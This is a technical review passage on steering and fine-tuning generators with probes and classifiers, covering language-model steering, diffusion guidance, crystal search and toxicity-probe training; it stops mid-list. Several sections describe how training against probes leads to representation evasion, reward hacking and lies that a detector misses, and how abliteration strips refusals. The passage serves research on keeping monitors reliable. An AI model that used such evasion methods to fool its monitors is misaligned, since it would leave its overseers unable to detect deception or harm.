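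They measured success with another classifier, which they trained on the final layer using separate data and whose gradient they never followed. They chose to evaluate activations partly because other researchers had criticized evaluations that rely on outputs alone. For each model and dataset, they then selected the attribute with the largest difference between the two methods on this classifier, and asked GPT-4o-mini to score how strongly the texts showed it. The table covers steering toward a single attribute. The classifier columns show the rise in the target attribute's probability, averaged over all attributes, and the judge columns show GPT-4o-mini's score from 0 to 1 for the selected attribute.

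| Model and task | Classifier: fixed vector | Classifier: K-Steering | Judge: fixed vector | Judge: K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, tones | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2, tones | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Mistral, tones | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2, debate styles | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2, debate styles | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

In the last row, K-Steering has a very large advantage according to the classifier but none according to the judge that read the texts. The classifier scored K-Steering above the fixed vector in 14 of 15 comparisons across combinations of one, two and three attributes. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of the 15 cases it saw, even though these were the cases where the classifier found the largest differences. A judge choosing at random would agree in at least 10 of 15 cases about 15% of the time.

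One likely reason for the disagreement is that the final-layer classifier reads the steered model's activations. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the edit can survive to the last layer and raise the score without affecting the words. Oozeer and colleagues also used this classifier to choose the layer at which each method intervened, which favors layers where the edit raises the classifier's score.

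In another test on Llama 3.2, they applied both methods at all layers and had GPT-4o-mini judge the text for success, strength and coherence. Both methods scored around 0.8 out of 1, and neither was clearly better across six pairs of debate styles. Taking more steps with a small step size generally improved K-Steering. With a large step size, the text soon became incoherent and the score fell to zero.

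### When the steering probe is also the judge

Using the steering probe itself to measure success is circular, because the method has already set the probe's score. *RAPTOR* contains a clear example. In it, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit a logistic probe with a penalty on the squared length of its weights and then steer along those weights. To steer toward a concept, they choose the strength that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999. This corresponds to a score of about 9.21, so an activation that scores z needs a step along w of length

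α = (9.21 − z)/‖w‖

The method leaves the activation alone if the probability is already high enough. Steering counts as successful when the probability reaches the target, which the formula guarantees, so the success rate is 100% for all four concepts in both directions. A probe fitted to random labels would also score 100%.

Readers can learn little about the text from the paper's measure, which counts a harmless sentence as successful steering toward hate speech. In that printed example, steering changed a sentence about social media and misinformation to "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." Perhaps the probe had partly learned to detect the topic of social groups, which often comes up in hate speech, but a single example can't settle this.

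Gao and colleagues mainly study how well probes classify text and how stable the probes' directions are. At the best layer, their probe averaged 86.6% accuracy over six models and six datasets. They acknowledge that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good text, and they ran a test in which a language model judged movie-related texts without being told which method had produced them. Among the outputs the judge considered valid, their probe controlled sentiment more strongly than a competing method of finding the direction, with similar text quality. This test provides independent evidence of control over sentiment, but not over hate speech or the other concepts.

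Because steering doesn't change the weights, a developer can always run the finished text through the model again with steering off and score the new activations with the probe. Steering no longer directly affects the activations, so a good score must come from the text itself. This check is easier than using an independent judge but doesn't replace one, because the probe may still misclassify the text.

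### Activations outside their normal range

When strong steering pushes activations outside their normal range, the text gets worse and the probe becomes unreliable, because it was not fitted on such activations. In the RAPTOR experiments, the median steering strength was between about 4 and 12, depending on the concept and direction, but the largest was 249.

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) steered a network that plans short round trips through a set of points. They did this with probes that predict the network's later moves. They checked each steered activation against the original by comparing their lengths, computing the cosine of the angle between them, and dividing the length of the change by the original length.

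| Steering strength | Length, relative to original | Cosine with original | Size of change, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.987 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.968 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.896 | 50% |

Their main experiment used a strength of 5. They also steered in random directions with changes of the same length, which helps separate the effect of the probe's direction from the general effect of disturbing the network.

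These checks catch large disturbances but can miss small ones in directions where activations hardly vary. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of about 1 in size, giving it a length of 64, and steering adds 3.2 at a right angle to it. The length grows by about 0.1%, the cosine is 0.999, and the change is 5% of the original length. The change is small by all three measures, but if activations normally vary in that direction with a standard deviation of only 0.05, it moves the activation 64 standard deviations. Linear probes tend to put large weights on such directions, so it is better to compare the change with the normal variation in its own direction.

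In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a model of normal activations to repair steered ones. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise, on a billion activations that Llama models produced while processing web pages. To repair a steered activation, they mix it in equal parts with random noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result resembles an ordinary activation but keeps much of what the steering added.

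Luo and colleagues tested the repair on vectors for positive sentiment, for personas such as an evil one, and for concepts found by an unsupervised method. A language model judged the texts, so the measure did not depend on the steering vectors. At the same level of fluency, repaired activations generally produced texts that expressed the concept more strongly. For sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, and larger diffusion models did better. The largest had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model it was used with. Applying the repair to unsteered activations made Llama 8B slightly worse at predicting text. The repair also treats each token separately, so it can't detect a combination of activations that is unusual only across several tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's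 error could also flag abnormal activations.

Those tests used added vectors rather than a probe's gradient. The gradient poses a harder problem. In the previous section's worked example, the gradient step fooled the probe with an activation that a civil reply could also have produced. A diffusion model trained on normal activations would leave such an activation roughly unchanged.

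## Guiding diffusion models with classifiers and with probes on their own activations

A diffusion model can also be the generator. To make an image, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little of it at each step until it reaches a finished image, x₀. At step t, the picture is a mixture

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 during generation. In training, the network receives such mixtures and learns to predict ε. During generation, this prediction gives a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the model draws that picture from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. An image can take 250 such steps, and each of them is a chance to steer.

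### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered these steps with the gradient of a separate image classifier. For a desired class y, they drew the next picture from

xₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ + sΣg, Σ), with g = ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

where the gradient is with respect to the picture and s sets the strength. Like PPLM's update, the formula comes from Bayes' rule. Over one small step, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is nearly a straight line, and multiplying a normal distribution by such a factor only moves its mean. The classifier has to judge pictures that are mostly noise, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on noisy images.

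Classifier guidance changes the picture itself, whereas PPLM changes activations, which may not affect the words. The classifier is a fixed outside network, so a given picture always gets the same score. But the gradient can still add faint patterns that raise the score and that people don't notice. Something like this happened in the first experiments, with a diffusion model that had no class information. At a gradient scale of s = 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the desired class, but they did not look like it. A larger s fixed the problem, and the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%.

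Multiplying the gradient by s is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If one image has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, guidance at s = 1 favors the first by a factor of 1.5. At s = 10 the factor is about 58, so the model produces clearer but less varied examples of the class.

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main measure was FID, which compares the statistics of another image classifier's activations on generated and real images. That classifier is called Inception, and a lower FID is better. The Inception score is high when Inception confidently assigns each image to a class and the images cover many classes. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

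| Diffusion model | Strength s | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
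| With class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

### Better images or a fooled classifier

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) objected that following a classifier's gradient at every step looks like an adversarial attack on that classifier. FID and the Inception score are also computed with an image classifier, so guidance might improve them by producing patterns that mislead such networks. *NatADiff* (2025) supports the comparison by using classifier guidance to make images that classifiers mislabel. It found that stronger guidance fools classifiers more often, and concluded that the attack works by the same mechanism as ordinary guidance.

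Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to predict the noise both with the class label and without it, and guided with the difference between the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(xₜ, y) − w ε(xₜ)

Here w is the guidance strength. The formula contains no classifier gradient, and the difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. This classifier-free guidance produced a similar trade-off between FID and Inception score. Guidance can therefore improve both measures without attacking a classifier, but this result doesn't show how much of the earlier improvement came from such an attack.

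Kawar and colleagues also guided a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients, but trained the classifier on attacked images. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model and classifier design. For each noisy training image, they changed it in up to seven gradient steps toward a wrong label, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake, and then trained the classifier to give the right label. The attack follows the classifier's gradients, so those gradients can no longer change arbitrarily without affecting the training loss.

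| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The two classifiers have nearly the same FID, and FID might be misleading anyway, so Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images. Each pair had one image from each classifier, with the same class and the same starting noise. They asked which image was more realistic and matched the label better, and collected about 25 answers per pair. Among the people who chose a side, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Of all 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference.

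This is good evidence that the robust classifier made images people like better, though its gradients may not be the only reason. Kawar and colleagues used the guidance strength that worked best for each classifier, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance would also produce the robust classifier's higher precision and lower recall. The survey included no unguided images, so it can't show how much of the ordinary classifier's large improvement in FID was visible to people.

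### Classifiers that have never seen noise

Training a new classifier on noisy images for every diffusion model is inconvenient, so some methods guide with existing classifiers that have seen only clean images. At each step, they estimate the finished image by subtracting the predicted noise ε̂:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) ε̂) / √aₜ

The classifier scores this estimate, and backpropagation carries the gradient through both the classifier and the diffusion model to xₜ.

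A classifier that was not trained on noisy images lacks the smoothing that such training provides, so its gradients are more likely to mislead. Shen and colleagues used one to guide a diffusion model toward images of an indigo bird. The classifier's loss became low even in a run that failed to produce the bird. To address this, they averaged the gradient over copies of the estimated image with random alterations, such as shifts, resizing or recoloring. This reduces the influence of patterns that fool the classifier only at one exact position or size.

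Shen and colleagues combined this averaging with a better choice of step size and tested the method on generating images from text descriptions. They guided with one version of CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, and measured the result with a larger version, so that images that had only fooled the first would gain less. Their method scored 27.7, while four earlier methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. The two versions of CLIP are closely related, so they may share errors. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the averaging from that of the step size.

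In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on clean celebrity photos to recognize women, then tested it on photos as they added noise in 400 steps. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 steps. Accuracy was high again when the classifier scored an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one, but its gradient still changed much more abruptly between neighboring steps than that of a classifier trained on noisy images. They therefore used a running average of the gradient, keeping 99% of the previous average at each step and adding 1% of the new gradient. With this average, a direction has little effect unless it keeps raising the score over many steps.

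Without these aids, guidance broke the generation process and produced no usable images. With both, guidance with the clean-image classifier gave an FID of 13.9 against real photos of the target class, better than guidance with the classifier trained on noise. The same method on larger photos also shows why the guiding classifier's own score is weak evidence. That classifier labeled more than 99% of the results as women, but Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered toward features the classifier associates with women. The FID against real photos of women improved by 7.5 points, which is better evidence of a change in content because it comes from a different network.

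### Readout Guidance: a gradient through the generator's own features

*Readout Guidance* (2023) replaces the outside classifier with a probe on the diffusion model's activations. The generator is Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights stay fixed. A small network called a readout head takes activations from several layers and predicts a property of the image, such as a person's pose or the distance of each point from the camera. The user supplies a target r, and each step adjusts the predicted noise:

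ε̂ ← ε̂ + w∇d(r, f(xₜ))

Here f(xₜ) is the head's prediction, d measures its distance from the target r, and w is the strength. The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the gradient to that noise moves the picture to bring the prediction closer to r.

K-Steering directly edits the activation its classifier takes as input, whereas Readout Guidance edits the noisy image, from which the model then recomputes its activations. Readout Guidance can therefore improve the prediction only by changing the image, although in principle that change could be a meaningless pattern.

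To test for this, the paper ran OpenPose, a program that locates people's joints, on the finished images. The targets were poses from 100 photographs. A joint counted as correct if its distance from the target was within 5% of the pose's size. The table gives the results for SDXL, the larger of two versions of Stable Diffusion. T2I-Adapter, the comparison method, is an added network trained to accept a pose as input.

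| Method | Training images for pose control | Correct joints |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | none | 1.2% |
| Readout Guidance | 100 | 15.2% |
| Readout Guidance | 8,500 | 24.3% |
| T2I-Adapter | 3 million | 24.1% |
| T2I-Adapter with Readout Guidance | 3 million and 8,500 | 54.5% |

OpenPose takes only the finished image as input, so activations that fooled the readout head would not have raised these numbers by themselves, and the guidance clearly changed the content. The check is not fully independent, because OpenPose also labeled the head's training images, and the head may have learned some of OpenPose's mistakes. A separate measure of image quality also improved slightly.

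Guidance could still damage the images. When it was too strong, or when the sampler added no fresh noise between steps, some images matched the pose fully but looked cartoonish or surreal, with little texture. The pose head measures only the pose, so it didn't penalize this. Heads that were not given the current noise level caused similar damage. *Readout Guidance* suggests weaker guidance, stopping it earlier, or starting from different noise. It also rescales the gradient so that an unusually large one can't cause an unusually large step. The method increases the time to generate an SDXL image from 14 seconds to 44.

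### Self-correcting search for crystals

A probe can also guide a diffusion model without gradients passing through the probe. In *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (April 2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a method it developed with the materials company Radical AI. The generator is MatterGen, a diffusion model that designs crystals. It starts from noise and gradually determines which elements a crystal contains and where the atoms are.

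Goodfire wanted to find crystals with a band gap between 4 and 6 electronvolts (eV). The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it largely determines whether a material is a conductor, a semiconductor or an insulator. Goodfire used a version of MatterGen that takes a desired band gap as input and applies classifier-free guidance. Only 15% of its crystals fell in the requested range, and 6.5% were also stable, unique and novel. A stable crystal is unlikely to break down into simpler compounds, a unique one differs from the others in the batch, and a novel one is not already known. Stronger guidance put more crystals in the range but also made the model repeat itself more.

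Goodfire trained a probe to predict the finished crystal's band gap from MatterGen's activations during denoising. At each step, MatterGen proposes a slightly cleaner crystal. The search accepts the proposal if the predicted band gap is better than before. If it is worse, the search may still accept it, with a probability that falls the worse the prediction gets. This is a Metropolis rule, a standard way to explore many possibilities without getting stuck at the first good one. In its usual form, if E measures the distance from the target, the search accepts a worse proposal with probability

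e^(−(E_new − E_old)/T)

where T sets the tolerance. With T = 0.5 eV, a proposal that is 0.5 eV further from the target would pass 37% of the time.

An alternative is to use an existing predictor that takes finished crystals as input. *Multi-property Feynman-Kac Steering of Crystal Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates the clean crystal from each partly denoised one, gives that estimate to the predictor, and uses the predictions to select among the partly denoised crystals. Goodfire's probe does not require this estimate because it is trained to predict the outcome from the model's activations on the unfinished crystal.

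The search increased the number of crystals that met all the requirements by about 27% or 30% (Goodfire gives both figures). With the 6.5% baseline, that would be about 83 to 85 successes per 1,000 crystals instead of 65. Search also did better than guidance alone at every guidance strength tested, so the improvement did not come only from choosing a better strength. But generating 30% more crystals without the search would yield roughly as many successes, so the benefit depends on how much computation the search adds, which Goodfire does not report.

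Goodfire calculated the success rates without relying on the probe's predictions. It filtered the finished crystals for stability, uniqueness and novelty and computed their approximate band gaps. The usual reference for stability is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy that machine-learning models often approximate. Goodfire cites DFT and MatterSim, one such model, but does not say which method produced the final stability results or band gaps, or where the probe's training labels came from. If the same predictor supplied both the labels and the final band gaps, the search could have favored crystals whose band gaps it gets wrong.

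Other work on MatterGen shows how much the checking procedure can affect results. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asked the model for a band gap of 3 eV and found many crystals near 0 eV, but it had skipped relaxation, which moves the atoms to a nearby arrangement of lower energy. The original MatterGen study relaxed its crystals before computing their band gaps with DFT, which removes many false zeros. *OxiGen* (2026), which also generates crystals, relaxes them with MatterSim and then applies a separate band-gap predictor with an average error of 0.193 eV on its test data. An error of that size matters mainly near the edges of a range 2 eV wide, but it could be larger for crystals selected by a search than for the known materials in the test data. Comparing search and baseline under one procedure, as Goodfire did, is therefore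 more informative than either success rate alone.

### Why selection puts less pressure on a probe

If a developer generates n complete samples and keeps the one that the probe scores best, no output can become more than n times as likely as before, because it has to be among the n samples to be chosen. Guiding generation with the probe's gradient, however, can lead to outputs that the model would almost never have produced otherwise, and on which the probe has not been tested.

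The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs. Let u be the share of the model's samples that score worse than a given one. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so if there are no ties the divergence from the original distribution is

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

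The divergence is the same for any probe and any kind of output. It grows slowly with the number of samples, reaching only 5.9 at a thousand. Classifier guidance, by contrast, adds ½s²(g·Σg) to the divergence at each step, a term that grows with the square of the guidance strength s and has no upper limit.

Selection can be unsafe even when the divergence is small. For example, a probe might work well except on one sample in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The chance of choosing such a sample from n candidates is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

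| Samples, n | KL divergence | Chance of choosing a worthless sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 3.2% |
| 195 | 4.28 | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% |

Such errors hardly matter with 32 samples, the number Prasad and colleagues use to select factual text, but they dominate with 1,000, even though the probe is just as accurate. Drawing more samples helps only while the best real outputs score higher than the worst mistakes.

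Image researchers call this verifier hacking, where a verifier is any model that scores finished images. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) selected the best of 195 images with several verifiers and describes how their biases can differ, since selecting for beauty can favor images that omit part of the prompt, while selecting for prompt match can favor ugly ones. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) points out that such searches could be used to find a verifier's weaknesses, and that the resulting images could help train a better one. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) recommends limiting verifier hacking by searching near one starting noise instead of drawing many unrelated ones.

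Self-correcting search selects at every step, so the limit for choosing among finished samples does not apply to it. If a search always took the better of two proposals, each choice would add up to 0.19 to the divergence, and 250 choices could add 48. Repeated selection also somewhat resembles gradient guidance. Two proposals for the next step differ only by random noise, and picking the better one moves the picture, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations along the gradient of the score, whereas a guided step can move it any distance in that direction. Goodfire's rule selects less strongly than always taking the better proposal, because it accepts some worse ones. In principle, raising the share of successful crystals from 6.5% to 8.5% requires a divergence of only 0.003, so very light selection could produce an improvement of this size.

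## Fine-tuning a model against toxicity probes

Training a generator changes its weights, which changes the activations that a probe takes as input. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B against toxicity probes on its own activations in two ways, then checked whether probes could still detect toxicity in the trained model. One method sends gradients through the probe, and the other uses the probe only to rank replies. Both methods used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

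### The probe in a supervised loss

The supervised method would suit a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text, such as social media posts, without becoming more toxic. Wehner and Fritz trained the model for one epoch on 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 2 million online comments. Their loss was the language-modeling loss plus the probability of toxicity that the probe assigned to each batch's average activation, with λ = 1.

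This loss is computed on a fixed set of toxic comments. The language-modeling term makes the model more likely to write such comments. The penalty can fall only if the probe scores the model's activations on these comments as less toxic. It therefore directly rewards representation evasion, and more civil replies can come only as a side effect. The model can easily lower the penalty by shifting all activations by the same amount in the direction opposite the probe's weights.

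### Ranking pairs for preference training

Their other method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. The training data consist of prompts with two replies each, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. If π is the probability of a reply under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the original model, the loss for one pair is

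m = β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

At the start the two models agree, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Wehner and Fritz used β = 0.1. With that value, the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's has to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to lower the loss to 0.31. For replies of 64 tokens, that is growth of about 17% per token.

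Wehner and Fritz used the probe only before training, to rank the original model's replies to 10,000 comments, so it does not appear in this formula. No gradient passes through the probe, and representation evasion cannot improve the ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 counts the same as a pair scored 0.31 and 0.30. For comparison, they also ranked replies with the text classifier and with the average of ten probes.

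### Toxicity before and after

The table shows the share of replies to 100 new comments that the text classifier labeled toxic, and the AUROC of three kinds of probe on the trained model. The training probes were fitted to the original model and used in training. For the supervised run without a penalty, the training-probe figure is for the same kind of probe, but not one used in training. The two held-out probes were fitted to the original model on separate data. The third kind consists of two refitted probes.

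| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranked by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ranked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

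Before training, 22% or 23% of the replies were toxic. All three DPO runs lowered this share, and all three supervised runs raised it. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and warn that the results are noisy. One DPO run lowered the share from 23% to 14%, a fall of about 1.6 standard errors if the replies before and after training are treated as independent samples. That run alone is weak evidence, but the other two DPO runs also lowered the share.

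The supervised penalty made a difference of three replies in 100. In another set of runs with the same settings, the shares were 40% without a probe and 37% with ten, so repeating a run can change the result by almost as much as the penalty does. A larger penalty did not clearly help either. With ten probes, the shares were 37% at λ = 1, 36% at 10, 32% at 100 and 34% at 1,000. Perplexity on new toxic comments was 33.3 without the penalty and 33.4 with one probe, so the penalized model predicted toxic comments practically as well as the unpenalized one. One would expect this if the penalty mostly changed the activations and not the content.

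The supervised penalty also did little damage to the probes. When the model was trained against one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and refitting brought it to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, which preserved their order, so a lower cutoff would restore most of the accuracy. But they do not report average scores, which would show how many toxic replies a monitor with the old cutoff would now miss.

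*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) later found a sharper contrast between the two uses of a probe in experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Linear-probe scores used as a reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, while linear-probe penalties placed directly in the loss eventually failed in all three. Fel and colleagues found that the direction along which the probed property could be read rotated more when they sent gradients through the probe than when they used their other training methods.

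### Why the text classifier did worse

Wehner and Fritz's main result is that toxicity stayed easier to detect after DPO with probe rankings than after DPO with classifier rankings. They had expected the opposite. Their hypothesis is that training on probe rankings requires the model to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones by the features the probe reads, which helps preserve those features. But DPO with the text classifier also requires the model to distinguish toxic replies from civil ones, presumably on many of the same pairs. Neither version rewards the model for making anything harder for a probe to detect, so it is not very surprising that the probes still worked after DPO with probe rankings. The drop in detectability after DPO with classifier rankings is the result that needs explaining.

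Part of that drop is probably an artifact. The refitted probes reached only 0.770 on a model where the held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866, so the refitted probes must have missed some toxicity information that a linear probe could read. They may have had too few toxic replies to learn from, since only 11% of this model's replies were toxic. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 comments as the toxicity rates, they compare about 11 toxic replies with 89 harmless ones, and the standard error of the 0.770 is roughly 0.09. Sampling error could then explain the gap to the one-probe model, but it is unlikely to explain the gap to the ten-probe model.

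The replies may also differ between the trained models. DPO with the text classifier lowers the probability of the replies that the classifier rates most toxic, and the same classifier then labels the remaining replies as toxic or non-toxic. If the only toxic replies left are borderline cases, any probe will be less accurate at separating them from non-toxic ones, even if the model represents toxicity exactly as before. Running one fixed set of labeled replies through all the trained models would rule this out.

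Studies of ordinary DPO give some reason to doubt that it erases toxicity from a model's activations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO hardly changed the weights that promote toxic words in GPT-2, although the model wrote fewer such words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured activations along a toxicity probe's direction in four models. Suppressing the neurons most closely aligned with that direction accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all neurons, with slightly more than half moving away from the toxic direction and the others toward it. So DPO can lower a probe's scores even when no probe is used in training, but it does so through many small adjustments that seem unlikely to make toxicity undetectable in the activations.

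### Ten probes instead of one

An ensemble of probes should be harder to fool than a single probe if its members make different mistakes. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to separate sets of 500 replies, and the average cosine between their weight vectors was only 0.25. Suppose that each vector, scaled to length 1, consists of a part common to all ten and an unrelated part of its own. A cosine of 0.25 then means that the common part makes up a quarter of the squared length. Averaging the ten vectors preserves the common part and divides the squared length of the rest by ten, so the common part's share rises to

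0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/10) ≈ 77%

The average should therefore depend much less on chance features of one training sample. It may still be easy to fool, because all ten probes could use the same low-variance directions to cancel noise.

The ensemble helped little. For DPO, Wehner and Fritz averaged the ten probes' probabilities, and 15% of replies were toxic, compared with 14% for one probe. The AUROC of the held-out probes was higher with the ensemble (0.994 versus 0.938), but each figure comes from a single run. For the supervised loss, they compared averaging the probes, picking one at random for each batch, and using them in turn. Averaged over all values of λ, the shares of toxic replies were 39%, 39% and 35%, respectively. They chose to use the probes in turn, and the main run gave 35%, the same as a single probe. Since probes refitted after probe-based training reached an AUROC of at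 least 0.926 in every run, they conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary where a developer can refit the probes.

Ensembles may matter more for properties other than toxicity. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer, though they kept updating the probes during training.

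### What a test on toxicity can show

Toxicity is visible in the text, so a developer does not need a probe to reduce it. The text classifier worked slightly better, as Wehner and Fritz had expected, and they offer the study as a proof of concept for properties such as deception. This visibility helps in studying evasion because one can read the replies and see whether they improved. But high AUROC after training does not mean that the model stopped producing toxic content internally. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or left it in place while making the replies harmless.

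Probe rankings are more useful where good labels are scarce. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted a probe to 500 pairs of replies that people had ranked, used it to rank up to 50,000 more, and trained models on the result. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe agreed with the human ranking only 57% to 62% of the time, but people agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. With DPO, a language model judged the resulting models' replies better than those of models trained directly on the 500 human-ranked pairs in four of five cases. Direct training caught up when it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human rankings.

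DPO was the most sensitive to the probe's mistakes of the four preference methods tested. Training the smallest model as if some labels might be wrong raised the share of comparisons it won or tied from 37% to 67% against a model trained with 50,000 human rankings. So a probe used for ranking can change what a model writes even when the probe is wrong about many pairs, as long as its mistakes are not systematic.

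### Labeling preferences with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where mistakes are systematic and training rewards them. They simulated labelers who prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector flags it. The detector was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B that always ran on the original model's activations, so only a lie's wording could keep it from being flagged. The simulated labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 5% of the time. The best strategy was therefore to tell lies that the detector missed, an incentive absent from the toxicity experiments.

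Three conditions determined whether the model learned this strategy. The first was how much it could explore. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards, the model lied in more than 85% of its replies when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, which learns only from existing pairs of replies, it lied in less than 25% at realistic detection rates, which is not necessarily an improvement because the original model lied in 22%. The second condition was the detector's accuracy. GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. The third was the KL penalty. At a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero.

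Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend accurate detectors, little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. They also tested a reward model (the network that supplies GRPO's rewards) that had learned more precisely which lies the detector misses. At a given detection rate, this reward model generally led to more lying, so a more capable training setup may need a better detector to produce an equally honest model.

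## Fine-tuning against harmfulness and honesty probes, fixed and updated

A probe score may have more effect on training when no other loss works against it. Wehner and Fritz added their probe score to a loss that also trained the model to write toxic comments. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues made the probe's score the only signal for better behavior and applied the probe to answers the model wrote itself. The results differed sharply between keeping the probe fixed during training and refitting it after every update.

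For harmfulness, they started from two models that answer most harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, an early open model with weak safety training. The other is Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that finds and removes the directions in a model's activations that produce refusals. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

### The training loop

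Libon and colleagues fitted the first harmfulness probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers with safety labels. Every token takes the label of its whole answer, so even an innocent word counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful answer. The probe reads layer 19. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model answers 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, in up to 256 tokens each.
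2. The probe scores the activation at every token of the answers, but not of the prompts.
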